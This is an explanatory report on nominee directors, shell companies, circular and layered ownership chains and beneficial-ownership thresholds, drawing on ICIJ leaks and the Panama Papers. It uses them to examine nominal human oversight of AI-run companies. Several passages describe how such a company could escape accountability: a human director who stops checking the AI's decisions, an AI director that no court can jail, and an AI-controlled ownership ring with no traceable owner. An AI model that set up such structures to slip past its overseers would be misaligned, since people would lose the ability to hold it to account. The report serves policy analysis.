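# Nominee directors and shell companies as a warning about nominal human oversight of AI

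## What is a nominee director, and why does company law want a human on the board?

A nominee director is a person who appears in a company's official records as one of its directors but acts on somebody else's instructions. Some of these arrangements are open and ordinary, as when an investor puts a colleague on the board to look after its stake. Other nominees are paid a fee to sign the documents they are sent, and may know nothing about the business. British and American law both require human beings on the board, but for decades some companies have met that requirement on paper by hiring nominees while other people kept real control. A law that put a human in charge of a company run by artificial intelligence would impose much the same requirement, so it helps to know why company law requires a human.

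### Owners, managers and the company itself

A company is a legal person, which means it can hold rights and owe debts apart from the people behind it. The law professor Stephen Bainbridge writes in *Corporate Directors in the United Kingdom* (2017) that under US state law a corporation can sue, be sued and hold property in its own name, much as a natural person (a human being) can. Because of this separation, shareholders have limited liability and risk only the money they paid, or promised to pay, for their shares. If a company fails owing a builder £50,000, the builder cannot ordinarily go after the shareholders' homes. This makes investment safer, but it leaves the builder dealing with a company that may own nothing and cannot go to prison.

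Shareholders own the company and directors run it. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the UK's model rules for private companies give directors the job of managing the business and exercising all the company's powers. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, divides the roles in the same way. Under its *General Corporation Law*, the board directs the corporation's business and affairs, while the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove the directors. In a small firm, one person often fills both roles. *Transparency & Trust*, a 2013 UK government discussion paper, counted around 1.5 million companies with a single shareholder, out of about 2.5 million. But the roles remain legally distinct, so one person can own a company while another is registered as its director.

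### The hired name

Much of the nominee trade serves shell companies, which have little or no business, staff or premises of their own. Plenty of shells are harmless, such as one a family uses to hold a house. Formation agents, also known as corporate service providers, set them up for clients. CMI's *Preventing the misuse of shell companies*, a paper from a Norwegian research institute, describes agents ranging from large firms that sell thousands of shells a year to law firms with a sideline and individuals with a website. The client is the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company, whoever's name is on its documents. Regulators need a threshold to apply this definition. British anti-money-laundering rules in 2013 set it at more than 25% of the shares or votes, the point at which a holder can block certain decisions, and also included anyone who controlled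 the management by other means.

A beneficial owner can stay out of sight behind a nominee shareholder or a nominee director. A nominee shareholder is a person or firm that holds shares in its own name for someone else, votes as that person directs and passes on the dividends. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines a nominee director in its March 2023 *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* as someone who "routinely exercises the functions of the director" under the direct or indirect instructions of a nominator, who in many cases is the beneficial owner. The word "routinely" normally excludes a one-off delegation. No contract is necessary, so a cousin or an employee who signs as a favour can be a nominee.

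"Nominee director" can also mean a quite different kind of director. A pension fund with a large stake may have the right to choose one board member. Parent companies put their own managers on the boards of subsidiaries, and German employees have representatives on supervisory boards. These directors read the papers, argue and vote. FATF places them at one end of a spectrum and the "signature for sale", a front with no real knowledge or control of the company, at the other. It allows countries to exempt them from its measures against nominees where the risk of abuse is low and the authorities already know the beneficial owner. The Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) is generally hostile to nominees, but accepts that an institutional investor may need its own director, provided that the director holds a licence and a government authority records who made the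 appointment. In this report, "nominee director" with no mention of an investor or parent company means someone hired to lend their name.

At least in British law, a director appointed by an investor has some latitude but is not simply the investor's mouthpiece. *Directors' duties*, a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, warns that a director should not act in the interest of any individual or group, and gives a controlling shareholder's appointee as its example. Tax Justice Network describes such a director as acting on the shareholder's behalf. Practice probably falls somewhere between the two, with the appointee presenting the investor's view to the board but having a duty to vote in the interest of the company as a whole.

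Some of the reasons given for using nominee directors are respectable. The UK government accepted in 2013 that owners may want to keep out of the media. Ian Taylor, who with his father served as director of hundreds of companies, told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that some clients suffer discrimination over their citizenship and others want to avoid "problems from jealous family members" (*'Fatal Blow' Against Sham Corporate Directors Not So Fatal After All*). A foreign owner may also need a director who lives locally, which helps to explain why FATF gives "resident director" as another name for the nominee. The service is not in itself illegal.

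These are all reasons to keep an owner's name off a public record or to have someone present locally, and none of them requires a director who knows nothing about the company. Yet ICIJ's *Faux Corporate Directors Stand in for Fraudsters, Despots and Spies* describes a Panama firm that sold ignorance as part of the service, promising clients nominees who would be "completely ignorant to the happenings of your corporation". The UK government judged that most nominee services advertised a cheap and easy way to conceal control.

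Section 251 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* defines a shadow director as a person whose "directions or instructions" the company's directors are accustomed to follow. That person may be a human or a company. Witney's *Duties owed by shadow directors* traces the wording to an Act of 1917, which did not yet use the name. A professional adviser does not become a shadow director merely because the board takes the advice, and for some purposes neither does a parent company whose subsidiary's directors habitually obey it. The definition lets a court treat a hidden owner much like a director on the register. But prosecutors must first identify the owner and then prove how far the owner's influence went, and dishonest owners use nominees to make both steps hard.

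### What the human is for

Before October 2008 the board of a British company could consist entirely of corporate directors, meaning companies or other legal bodies. Since then, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* has required every company to have "at least one director who is a natural person". An office-holder such as the Archbishop of Canterbury also meets this requirement. Companies that had only corporate directors when the Act passed had until October 2010 to appoint a human, according to Squire Patton Boggs' client briefing *Companies Act 2006* (2010). A minister can order a company with no human director to appoint one within a period of one to three months. Ignoring the order is an offence, for which the company and any officer in default, including a shadow director, can be fined.

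The human director must be at least 16 and must not be disqualified. Section 155 sets no minimum hours or training and includes no test of whether the person knows what the company does. The UK government conceded in 2013 that this meant nothing stopped the one required human from being a nominee.

The British government wanted a human on the board because corporate directors made companies harder to investigate. If a corporate director had gone out of business, its documents and its own directors were hard to trace. About a quarter of corporate directors were foreign companies, so British investigators depended on help from abroad. Officials also found dormant companies serving as directors, and wondered how a dormant company could carry out a director's duties. Bainbridge cites an estimate by the Serious Fraud Office that corporate directors featured in a quarter of its cases, although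 fewer than 0.5% of active companies had one. The gap is large, but the agency sees only suspected fraud, and the figures cannot show how much of that fraud a human director would have stopped.

Given these reasons and the duties that the Act places on every director, a human director has three jobs: to make decisions, to know what the company is doing, and to answer for it.

The first job rests on section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006*, under which a director "must exercise independent judgment". A director may still follow an agreement that the company has properly made and that restricts the board's future choices, or act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. Directors can also delegate and take advice, as long as they apply their own judgement to the advice, but they cannot hand over the judgement itself. The UK government thought it strongly arguable in 2013 that directors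 who contract out of managing the company breach their duties in every case. The standard nominee does this by signing the power away in a private document.

A director's knowledge comes under section 174 of the *Companies Act 2006*, the duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. Directors must act as a reasonably diligent person would with the general knowledge, skill and experience reasonably expected of someone in their role, plus any that they themselves have. A director's own expertise can raise this standard, but inexperience cannot lower it, so a qualified accountant on the board has to see what an accountant would see, and a novice cannot plead inexperience. According to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, courts traditionally expected no more skill than a person with the director's own knowledge and experience would have. Under that rule, ignorance was some defence.

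The third job needs a person who can be physically detained and who has a reputation to lose. A claimant can serve papers on a human director and sue, and a court can impose a ban or a prison sentence. Disqualification keeps an unfit director out of company management for up to 15 years, and breaking the ban is a crime. In 2013, the UK government put the annual totals at around 1,200 disqualifications and 90 prosecutions. Most disqualifications come after a company has become insolvent. Of the 1,031 in 2012–13, 969 arose from insolvencies and four from investigations of live companies. One reason is that directors owe their duties to the company, and in a shell with a single hidden owner, the only person in a position to complain on the company's behalf is the one who hired the nominee.

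A director can do one of the three jobs without doing the others. A creditor can sue a hired signatory who lives in Cardiff, and a court can disqualify her, even though she has decided nothing and knows nothing. If she lives on a Pacific island, she may not do even the third job. Section 155 by itself requires only that a human being hold the office. The duties in sections 173 and 174 demand much more, but they work mainly through punishment after the event, and they bind the person who has the least say in what the company does.

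### One human or a whole board of them

Delaware is stricter and requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, a rule Bainbridge describes as universal among American states. In 2015 the British Parliament voted for a similar rule, section 156A, which would let only natural persons become directors, subject to exceptions that ministers would write. Even a company within an exception would need at least one human director. Ministers postponed the change in September 2016 while they considered the exceptions. By August 2026 they had brought the section into force only for limited purposes, so a British company can still have any number of corporate directors as long as it has one human director.

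A stricter rule about who may sit on the board does not determine how much directors must find out for themselves. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, and on reports from officers, employees or outside experts whom the corporation has chosen with reasonable care. No director of a large company could work otherwise, but it means that a director's knowledge can lawfully be almost entirely second-hand. The American rule also does not cover limited liability companies, a popular alternative to the corporation. A corporation may manage one, and no natural person need be a manager.

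Some scholars question whether directors need to be human. Bainbridge, with his colleague Todd Henderson, would let professional firms serve as a company's board, and argues that Britain could deal with secrecy through better disclosure and with accountability through personal liability for the people in control. He has a case on the first two jobs, deciding and knowing, because a specialist firm with a full-time staff could well do both better than a few part-time individuals. His answer on the third, accountability, is weaker, because liability for controllers works only if the authorities can find them, and the nominee trade exists to prevent that. Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, goes further and argues that American corporations should be free to appoint AI systems as directors. This would split the jobs most sharply, because an AI director might decide well and know more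 about the company than any human on the board, but no court could jail it, and a ban would take away nothing it had earned.

An AI-run entity is a company or other legal body whose everyday decisions an AI system makes. Its legal director can be a human who leaves those decisions to the system. That director is a required human, meaning a person whom the law says an entity or AI system must have, whether as a director, a legal representative or an overseer. Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the person lacks the knowledge, time or power to change what happens. Nominee directors have provided this kind of oversight to human clients for decades, usually because a client wanted to hide. An AI-run entity might end up with nominal oversight without anyone hiding anything, because the system is quicker than its human, who has stopped checking its decisions. The similarity may be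 superficial, though, since a nominee's client is a person with secrets, and an AI system's decisions may leave a fuller record than a private telephone call does. If legislators require a human in charge of such a company, it is an open question whether that person will make its decisions, know what it does and answer for it, or only sign documents.

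## How does a nominee arrangement separate the name from the control?

Banks and suppliers will usually accept a registered director's signature as the company's, so a client who hires a nominee gives a stranger the means to empty the company's bank account. The client needs to stop the nominee from using the director's powers, and to use them personally, without the public knowing. In 2012 ICIJ and the Guardian described the private documents that do this, with examples from companies in the British Virgin Islands (BVI).

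### The three papers

The first document described in ICIJ's *How the nominee trick works* is the nominee's promise to do only what the owner says. In a 2010 version used by an agency in Vanuatu, the director of a BVI company declared, "I shall only act upon instruction from the beneficial owners." By signing, the director gives up making decisions, the first job that company law expects of a director.

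Even with the promise, every contract and bank form still needs the nominee's signature, and a nominee who signs papers may also read them. The second paper, a general power of attorney, avoids this by authorising somebody else to act in the company's name. In an example from 2005, a nominee living on the Caribbean island of Nevis gave a man in Moscow authority over "all and every business matter" of a BVI company, including its bank accounts, contracts and debts. The owner can then act without asking the nominee, who no longer sees what the owner does. The nominee therefore loses the second job, knowing, as well as what was left of the first. The Panama firm that promised clients "completely ignorant" nominees could keep that promise only with an arrangement of this kind.

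The third paper is a resignation letter that the nominee signs but leaves undated. It can help the nominee avoid the third job, answering for the company, because if trouble comes, somebody can fill in a date that makes the nominee appear to have left beforehand. Tax Research UK describes another use, in which the owner can date the letter at any time to dismiss the nominee without a conversation. This protects the owner if the nominee gets greedy or has second thoughts.

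The letter gives the nominee the weakest protection of the three. ICIJ wrote that it "supposedly" lets the nominee escape liability, and the caution is justified. Resigning does not ordinarily cancel a director's responsibility for what happened before, and any document the nominee signed after the supposed departure date will contradict the letter. Living far away probably protects a nominee better. According to ICIJ, the more brazen nominees chose places such as Vanuatu and Nevis to stay out of reach of rich countries' tax and legal authorities. They avoided the BVI because it recognises British law, and creditors could in theory have pursued them there.

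Not every nominee signed the full set of documents. Two men in London, directors of more than 200 companies with Russian clients, told ICIJ that they had signed only the resignation. One agency had advertised that the nominee agreement and power of attorney were confidential, but it told The Guardian, for *The offshore trick* (2012), that it had dropped that website some time before. The blog tonymusings (2017) quotes an agency that charged €400 a year for a human nominee director of a Mauritius company, including a notarised power of attorney and an undated resignation. This is only one advertisement, but a fee that low would not pay for many hours of a director's attention.

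The arrangement also has a weakness for the owner, who has to show the power of attorney to someone to use it. To operate the company's account, the owner normally has to show it to the bank, so the owner's name may be in the bank's files even if it is missing from every public record.

### The shares and the indemnity

A nominee director hides who runs the company, but the list of shareholders would still reveal the owner. A client who wants to hide both also uses a nominee shareholder, who signs a declaration of trust. The declaration states that the shares belong in substance to the client, and the nominee usually agrees to transfer them on request. A court can enforce it only if the client is willing to come forward and produce it. Unlike a power of attorney, the declaration can stay private for years, because the company can trade without anyone outside seeing it.

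British and EU ownership rules identify the client rather than the nominee, but an official can apply them only after learning that the private document exists. Schedule 1A of the British *Companies Act 2006* treats a nominee's shares as the client's, and treats voting rights as belonging to whoever controls their use. The European Union's *Article 53 Beneficial ownership through control* (2024), part of a new regulation against money laundering, lists formal and informal nominee arrangements among the possible means of controlling a company. The UK government's *Statutory guidance on the meaning of "significant influence or control" over companies* (2026) includes shadow directors among the people whom a company must report, but being a director is not enough on its own to put someone on that list.

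The last document is the indemnity, a promise by the client, or sometimes the agent, to repay the nominee for claims and legal costs that arise from the role. Like the resignation letter, it is meant to limit what the nominee has to answer for. If a creditor wins £50,000 from the nominee and the client reimburses it, the nominee loses no money. But an indemnity can't protect the nominee from prison or disqualification. It also depends on the client's willingness to pay, and the nominee needs it most when the client has disappeared.

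### A chain of companies

A nominee arrangement can work with a single company, but a client can add distance by placing further companies in between, each registered in a different country. Knobel and Seabarron (2020), writing for the Tax Justice Network, describe Mary, who owns company F, which owns G, which owns H, which owns the British company A. The British register may carry Mary's name because A has declared it. To check the declaration, someone must trace the shares through registers in the United States, Luxembourg and Panama. If one of the three has no usable record of shareholders, the ownership cannot be traced any further. By the Tax Justice Network's count, only 37 of 133 jurisdictions kept proper records of legal owners, and only 11 of those put them online.

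When another country's company register is closed, police cannot demand the papers themselves, because their powers end at the border. They usually have to send that country's authorities a formal request for legal assistance. The requests tend to go out one after another, since the investigator learns which country to ask next only from the previous reply. Suppose, for illustration, that each country gives a full answer four times out of five. The chance of getting through three countries is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and the chance of getting through six is about 26%. For another formation fee, the client can add a link that requires the investigator to send another request.

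A single link in an ownership chain can hide the real owner, even if the foreign authority replies promptly and the rest of the chain is open. *Complex Ownership Structures* (Knobel, 2021) lists several such links. A company may be registered where a lawyer can appear as shareholder in place of the real one, so the reply contains only the lawyer's name. Another may have issued bearer shares, paper certificates that belong to whoever physically holds them. A trust at the top of the chain may be in a country that does not require everyone involved in the trust to be identified.

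Most companies don't have long ownership chains. Knobel and Seabarron looked at 327,587 British companies in a commercial database and found that 74% had at most one company between them and a human shareholder. Only 0.5%, or roughly 1,600, had more than ten, and two had 23. One of those two belonged to a Canadian private equity group listed on the Toronto stock exchange. Its chain had 15 British layers and eight in the Cayman Islands, where looking up the owners of all eight would have cost nearly $300. A long chain can therefore be ordinary corporate structuring. A short chain also proves little, because the study followed only majority shareholdings and stopped at the first human, who might have been a nominee.

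Criminals do use complicated structures. FATF's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), written jointly with the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units, drew on more than 100 cases from 34 jurisdictions. Knobel quotes its finding that most of the cases involving tax evasion or fraud featured complex structures. But countries submitted the cases as examples of concealment, so the sample cannot show what share of complicated structures are criminal. Knobel and Seabarron also cite a bank compliance officer's rule of thumb, from the World Bank's *The Puppet Masters*, that a customer with more than three layers between the account and a human being has to explain why.

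### Why 24% can also be 40%

Even an investigator who can see the whole chain has to decide whether the person at the top owns enough to count. Suppose Anna owns 60% of company A, and A owns 40% of company B. One method multiplies the stakes, which gives her 24% of B (0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24), just below a 25% threshold. This is a fair measure of her share of the money, since £24 of every £100 of B's profit would reach her if both companies paid out all their profits. But her majority in A lets her decide how A votes its entire 40% of B, so a rule that counts a majority-owned company's whole stake gives her 40%.

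British law uses the second method. Under Schedule 1A, a person with a majority stake in a company indirectly holds all the shares that company holds, and this continues down a chain as long as each company has a majority stake in the next. The threshold is "more than 25%", so Anna meets it.

European countries have calculated indirect stakes in different ways. Deloitte Legal, for example, reports that German rules require control at each level and do not permit multiplication. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will replace these methods with a common one from 10 July 2027. Under Article 52, an owner is someone with 25% or more, and indirect stakes are multiplied down each chain and then added together. That would leave Anna at 24%, but Article 54 covers chains that mix ownership with control, and it includes anyone who controls a company with a direct ownership interest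 in B. Anna controls A, which owns 40% of B, so she counts as an owner in the EU as well.

British and European rules can treat the same owner differently. Suppose Ben owns 30% of company A, and A owns 60% of company B. Multiplying the two gives him 18% of B. Under the British rules, he indirectly holds none of B's shares because he has no majority stake in A, unless he dominates A in some other way. Article 54 of the European rules does include him, because it also covers people with an ownership interest in the company that controls B.

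Multiplying the stakes along a chain of companies understates control more as the chain gets longer. In Tax Justice Network's *More beneficial ownership loopholes to plug* (2019), Mary controls a company through a series of others, although her share works out at only 3.4%. Five successive stakes of 51% produce about that figure (0.51⁵ ≈ 0.0345). She has a majority at every level, so she can control the company at the bottom.

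The exact wording of the threshold also matters. If four people each hold 25% of a company, none of them counts as an owner in Britain on shareholding alone, because the threshold there is "more than 25%". All four will count under the new EU rule, because Article 52 sets the threshold at "25% or more". The law firm William Fry, however, describes the EU definition as unchanged from the older test of 25% plus one share.

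| Position of the shareholder | Multiplied stake | UK rule | EU rule from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, which owns 40% of B | 24% | Counts, at 40% | Counts, by controlling A |
| 30% of A, which owns 60% of B | 18% | Does not count | Counts, by having a stake in B's controller |
| One of four people with 25% each | 25% | Does not count | Counts |
| One of five people with 20% each | 20% | Does not count | Does not count |

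The table assumes that nobody has control by other means. Under British law, if the four equal holders have agreed in advance to vote together, each counts as holding all the shares. Someone who regularly directs the board counts as having control even with no shares. To catch people who stay below the threshold, the EU allows a lower one, normally no higher than 15%, for types of company with a high risk of money laundering. Seven equal shareholders, with 14.3% each, would still be below 15%.

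Five friends who each invest a fifth of the money fall below the reporting threshold and have hidden nothing. If one owner instead spreads the shares among five nominees, that person still owns all of them under the British rule, and a company that knowingly reports otherwise is giving false information. The two lists of shareholders may look identical to an outsider.

### Companies that own each other

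Companies can own each other in a ring, so that no person appears as an owner. Knobel's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* describes the simplest version. John sets up company A, which sets up and owns company B. He then transfers his shares in A to B, so that A and B own each other and tracing the shares never leads to a person. John probably still runs both companies, signing the contracts and managing the bank accounts. Knobel raises the example because a company that an AI system had registered and controlled might look much the same on paper. In the AI's case, though, there may be no person like John to find.

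Tax Justice Network describes a variant in which one person keeps a sliver. Mary owns 2% of A, and company B owns the other 98%. Company C owns B, and A owns C. Anyone who reads only the list of A's shareholders will put Mary at 2%. But the 98% belongs, by way of B and C, to A itself. If Mary's real share of A is *x*, she has her 2% plus the same share *x* of the remaining 98%:

*x* = 0.02 + 0.98*x*

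The solution is *x* = 1, so Mary owns everything. For John, who kept no shares, the equation becomes *x* = *x*, which is true of any number and so cannot identify the owner. An investigator has to find out who gives the orders instead. British and EU rules allow for this by also counting control by means other than ownership. The preamble to the EU regulation states that officials should look for such control alongside ownership, without waiting for the ownership test to fail.

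British law generally forbids a company from holding shares in its own parent, but the campaign group Global Witness reported in *Revealed* that 487 British companies belonged to circular ownership structures.

### What each party gets

Nominee directors give owners privacy and sometimes an argument for paying less tax. According to ICIJ, one provider, who moved from Cyprus to Dubai and then Mauritius, told customers that the main advantage was to place "management and control" outside a high-tax country. An owner could then claim that the company was run from a tax haven, wherever the owner lived. The Vanuatu agency offered a director with a purchased manorial title, Lord Stubbington, who would act as a front man and "attract attention away from you". The owner pays a fee but gives up very little, since the papers leave the owner in control of the money and the decisions.

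Agents earn more fees from complicated arrangements, because each link in a chain is another company to form and may need its own nominees. They also usually have the fullest records, since someone has to know which client goes with which name. The head of a London agency accepted that non-resident directors were open to abuse, but told ICIJ that he obtained "full proof of identity" from every customer. If so, an agency's files could show who is behind a company, which its service makes hard for anyone else to find out.

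The signer gets a fee for very little work and, as Tax Research UK notes, usually has no other interest in the company's dealings. Nominees make money by serving many companies. The South China Morning Post's *Revealed* reported that 28 of them had served more than 21,500. The provider who moved to Mauritius denied being a figurehead, and his lawyer told ICIJ that he could refuse to sign documents, change the instructions to the bank and resign. The law gives a registered director those freedoms, but a director who has signed the first of the three papers has promised not to use them, and an owner who holds an undated resignation can remove any director who tries.

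## How common were figurehead directors in the leaked records?

A registered director can refuse to sign a document, but needs time to read it to have a good reason for refusing. Journalists using leaked files have counted how many companies individual nominees served, with totals ranging from a few hundred to nearly 11,000. These counts roughly indicate how much attention any one company could have received. We cannot use them to work out what share of all companies have a figurehead on the board, because a leak covers only the customers of the firms whose files got out. Two reviews of criminal cases and a large field experiment provide some of the missing evidence.

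### The 28 names

In November 2012 ICIJ, the Guardian and the BBC programme Panorama published a joint investigation of the nominee trade. The reporters used documents leaked to ICIJ and searched public company registers. ICIJ's *Secret Files Expose Offshore's Global Impact* describes the leak as 2.5 million files on more than 120,000 offshore companies and trusts. According to ICIJ, the files were client records and internal emails, largely from Commonwealth Trust and Portcullis TrustNet, two firms that set up companies for other middlemen.

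They identified 28 nominees, most of them British, who had fronted more than 21,500 companies, or about 770 each. The launch article, the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012), also gives more than 19,000 companies and some 20 nominees for one part of the research, or about 950 each. ICIJ reported that some individuals had represented as many as 4,000 companies. Eight people connected with Atlas, the business that moved from Cyprus to Dubai and then Mauritius, had held directorships in 1,830 BVI companies and 3,613 British ones.

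The investigation's best-known nominee was Sarah Petre-Mears, who was from Bradford and lived on Nevis. Official records named her as a director of more than 1,200 companies in the Caribbean, Ireland, New Zealand and Britain, and her business partner, Edward Petre-Mears, as a director of at least another 1,100. The British register had 12 addresses for her. David Leigh reported in ICIJ's *Meet the Queen of Nevis* that most were post office boxes or the offices of formation agents, and that the only one that looked like a home was a cottage the family had left more than a decade earlier. For years a courier had brought her batches of company papers to sign for cash. An agent who used her services said that as far as his firm was concerned she had "acted as a genuine nominee", which is probably true and consistent with these arrangements.

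A director who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year and divides that time equally among 1,200 companies has 100 minutes a year for each. That might be enough for a company that owns one flat and pays one insurance bill. But the Petre-Mears names also appeared on casino sites and purchases of luxury property by Russians, and nobody could follow businesses like these in 100 minutes a year, let alone exercise independent judgement over them.

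ICIJ counted companies that the 28 "have represented", so some of the totals may include companies that had closed or changed directors, which would make the number on any given day lower. The reporters were also looking for names that recurred, which would have excluded anyone who signed for only one company, so 770 is the average for some of the busiest signers in the trade and not for nominees in general.

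Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR tried a more direct test. When they asked to meet the directors of an offshore company they had set up, the directors quit, according to KUNC's *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012).

### The clerks at Mossack Fonseca

In April 2016 ICIJ and its partners published the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca. The files covered 214,488 offshore entities, according to La Prensa's *Malpractices in the offshore industry are exposed*. Many of the firm's clients needed directors, and the firm supplied its own office staff to serve as them.

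The Miami Herald's *Did this Panama Papers housekeeper really direct a North Korean arms deal?* reports that Leticia Montoya, an employee of Mossack Fonseca, had sat on the boards of 10,969 companies, about one in twenty of all the entities in the leaked files. Her colleague Francis Perez had been a director of 10,544 and Katia Solano of 5,296. These totals probably overlap, since colleagues could sit on the same board, so adding them would overcount the companies. Panama's Public Registry had nearly the same number for Montoya, listing her in 10,967 companies that the firm created, according to Panamá América's *Mossack y Fonseca another international scandal*.

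At the end of 2015 Montoya earned $900 a month and lived in a working-class district with an unreliable water supply. Panamá América's *Mossack Fonseca* reported that the firm charged $150 a year per company for directors, and quoted a lawyer's estimate that her name brought in $1.5 million a year. The estimate assumes that nearly all her companies were active and paying at the same time, so it is probably much too high. Even a tenth of that amount would have been about 14 times her annual salary.

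The table applies the 2,000-hour year to the nominees in both leaks, on the unrealistic assumption that each held all of their directorships at once.

| Nominee | Companies | Minutes per company per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 28 | about 770 | 156 |
| Sarah Petre-Mears | 1,200 | 100 |
| Highest total among the 28 | 4,000 | 30 |
| Katia Solano | 5,296 | 23 |
| Leticia Montoya | 10,969 | 11 |

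Montoya's total built up over decades. If her appointments were spread evenly over 30 years and each lasted five, she would have had about 1,800 companies at a time and a little over an hour a year for each. These durations are hypothetical, but no plausible ones would have left her time to do a director's job on top of her office work. Jack Blum, a Washington lawyer who spent decades investigating money laundering, told the Miami Herald that with numbers like these "there's no way in hell they know anything about the corporation".

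Mossack Fonseca also used a nominee's name to answer an official inquiry. In 2011 the head of the BVI's Financial Investigation Agency wrote to ask about a company called Fincom Trade, and an officer of the firm replied that the beneficial owner was Nesita Manceau, of Port Vila in Vanuatu. Manceau was a nominee director who, according to her former husband, had once worked as a housekeeper and had six years of schooling. She was also the director of a company that owned SP Trading, which had leased a cargo plane that Thai officials found carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons in December 2009. Neither the investigators nor the public could have learned from her name who was giving the orders.

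Mossack Fonseca itself often did not know who owned its companies. A second leak covered the firm's last months, and Re:Baltica's *Inside the fall of Mossack Fonseca* reports that two months after discovering the breach, the firm could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active BVI companies or 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, nearly 28,000 companies in all. The firm's lawyer replied, in ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Mossack Fonseca’s Chaotic Scramble*, that its clients were the lawyers, bankers and accountants who ordered the companies, and that it "always" knew what it had to know about owners. So the files of an agency like Mossack Fonseca may well lead only to another middleman, whose own files may be in another country.

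### Directors who said they knew nothing

Some people named in the records said they had never agreed to their roles. Letitia Diergaardt, a receptionist in Windhoek, was listed as the shareholder of nine BVI companies registered within two weeks in April 2007. She denied all knowledge of them, according to reporting by The Namibian that the Tax Justice Network summarised.

The earlier leak included two Latvians who were not among the 28, Stan Gorin and Erik Vanagels, whose names appeared on hundreds of companies. One of the companies in Gorin's name registered a firm that the CIA later used to buy the site of a secret prison in Lithuania. In 2011 a Ukrainian television journalist found Gorin working as an insurance broker in Riga. Gorin told both the journalist and ICIJ that he had nothing to do with the companies. The journalist could not find Vanagels, but a woman who said she knew him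 described him as a half-blind vagrant. The Sunday Times' *Boozy Latvian ‘billionaire’ is smokescreen for fraud* later reported that thousands of firms had used his name.

A director's denial is hard to assess, because a paid nominee in trouble would say the same thing as someone whose identity was stolen. Others fall in between, having signed something once without understanding what it committed them to. Reporters who visited Consett, a town in the north of England, found residents serving as directors of more than 1,000 online businesses, and some said they knew nothing about their roles. According to the Taipei Times (2016), one of the businesses, Thunder Flash, offered a three-day free trial and then billed customers $40 a month. The Mawsons, a Consett family, said they had been completely unaware of the practice. The Consett investigation did not rely on a leak from an offshore firm,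 so this kind of ignorance is not limited to offshore companies.

### What the leaks leave out

The 2012 files came largely from two firms and the Panama Papers from one, so neither was a random sample of formation agents. A firm that supplies its own clerks as directors will produce very high totals that may not be typical of the trade. The 21,500 companies counted in 2012 also included some that reporters had found in public registers, so dividing that number by the 120,000 companies and trusts in the leak, which gives 18%, does not show what share of them had one of the 28 as a director.

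The Pandora Papers of 2021 came from a wider range of firms. ICIJ obtained almost 12 million files from 14 offshore service firms, and more than 150 news outlets spent two years on them, according to the Miami Herald. No total like Montoya's seems to have come out of the files, so they add little to the count, but they have helped reporters examine particular firms. Finance Uncovered's *Seychelles secrets*, for example, used them to investigate a Seychelles business that set up British firms whose real owners stayed hidden.

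Appearing in a leak is also not evidence of a crime. ICIJ accepted in a 2013 press release, *International Consortium Of Investigative Journalists Lifts Veil On Offshore World*, that many people who use offshore companies are making legitimate transactions. Jason Sharman, a political scientist who studies offshore secrecy, told ICIJ that most offshore companies and nominee directors are up to "pretty boring things", but that anyone who was doing something bad would certainly use a nominee. Even if every wrongdoer used a nominee, most people who use nominees could still be doing nothing wrong.

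### What investigators found in criminal cases

Two reviews started with known or suspected wrongdoing and looked at how the owners had hidden. *The Puppet Masters* (van der Does de Willebois, Halter and colleagues, 2011), a study for a joint World Bank and UN programme on stolen assets, examined 213 investigations of large-scale corruption from 80 countries. In 150 of them, involving about $56.4 billion in proceeds, at least one company, trust or similar body had at least partly concealed who owned the money. Ordinary companies featured in 128 of the 150. In just over a third of the cases, officials used a company or other body set up in their own country of residence, so hiding did not always require going offshore.

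Sharman co-wrote the study. ICIJ summarised its finding on nominee directors without a percentage, reporting that they regularly emerge in corruption scandals. The researchers included only cases that involved a senior official or someone with similar influence, usually more than $1 million, and a corporate body used at least partly for its anonymity. The 150 cases are therefore a good guide to how powerful people hide large bribes, but a poor guide to everyday use of shell companies.

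The 2018 FATF review comes closer to a count of nominees, with nominee directors or shareholders in a large majority of its 106 cases. Informal nominees, such as spouses, children and business associates, were a particular problem. The leaks probably exaggerate the share of nominees who are professionals, because a client who puts a brother on the board does not need to order a nominee from Mossack Fonseca, and the brother would not appear on the boards of thousands of companies.

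Professionals were also involved in most of the cases. The reviewers judged that about half of the intermediaries were complicit, which leaves many who were careless or deceived. Only four intermediaries in the collection had reported a suspicion to the authorities, and all four worked in countries where anti-money-laundering rules cover their professions.

Collections of criminal cases are a poor guide to how risky nominees are in general, just as they are for complicated ownership structures. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 companies are criminal, and that 900 of those use nominees, as do 9,900 (10%) of the 99,000 honest companies. Then 90% of criminal companies use nominees, but only 900 of the 10,800 companies with nominees, about one in twelve, are criminal.

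### Emails to 3,773 formation agents

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers to avoid relying on cases that had already come to light. They invented 21 consultants, each of whom wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep business confidential. Through internet searches, they found 3,773 formation agents and law firms in 182 countries and sent them 7,466 emails in the consultants' names, each asking about the price and the identity documents required. The international standard was that the provider should know who the real owner was, and the researchers counted a reply as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo identity document.

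The team assigned different versions of the email at random. The control version came from a consultant in one of eight countries with low corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and worked on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions mentioned FATF's rule on identification, warned of penalties, or offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

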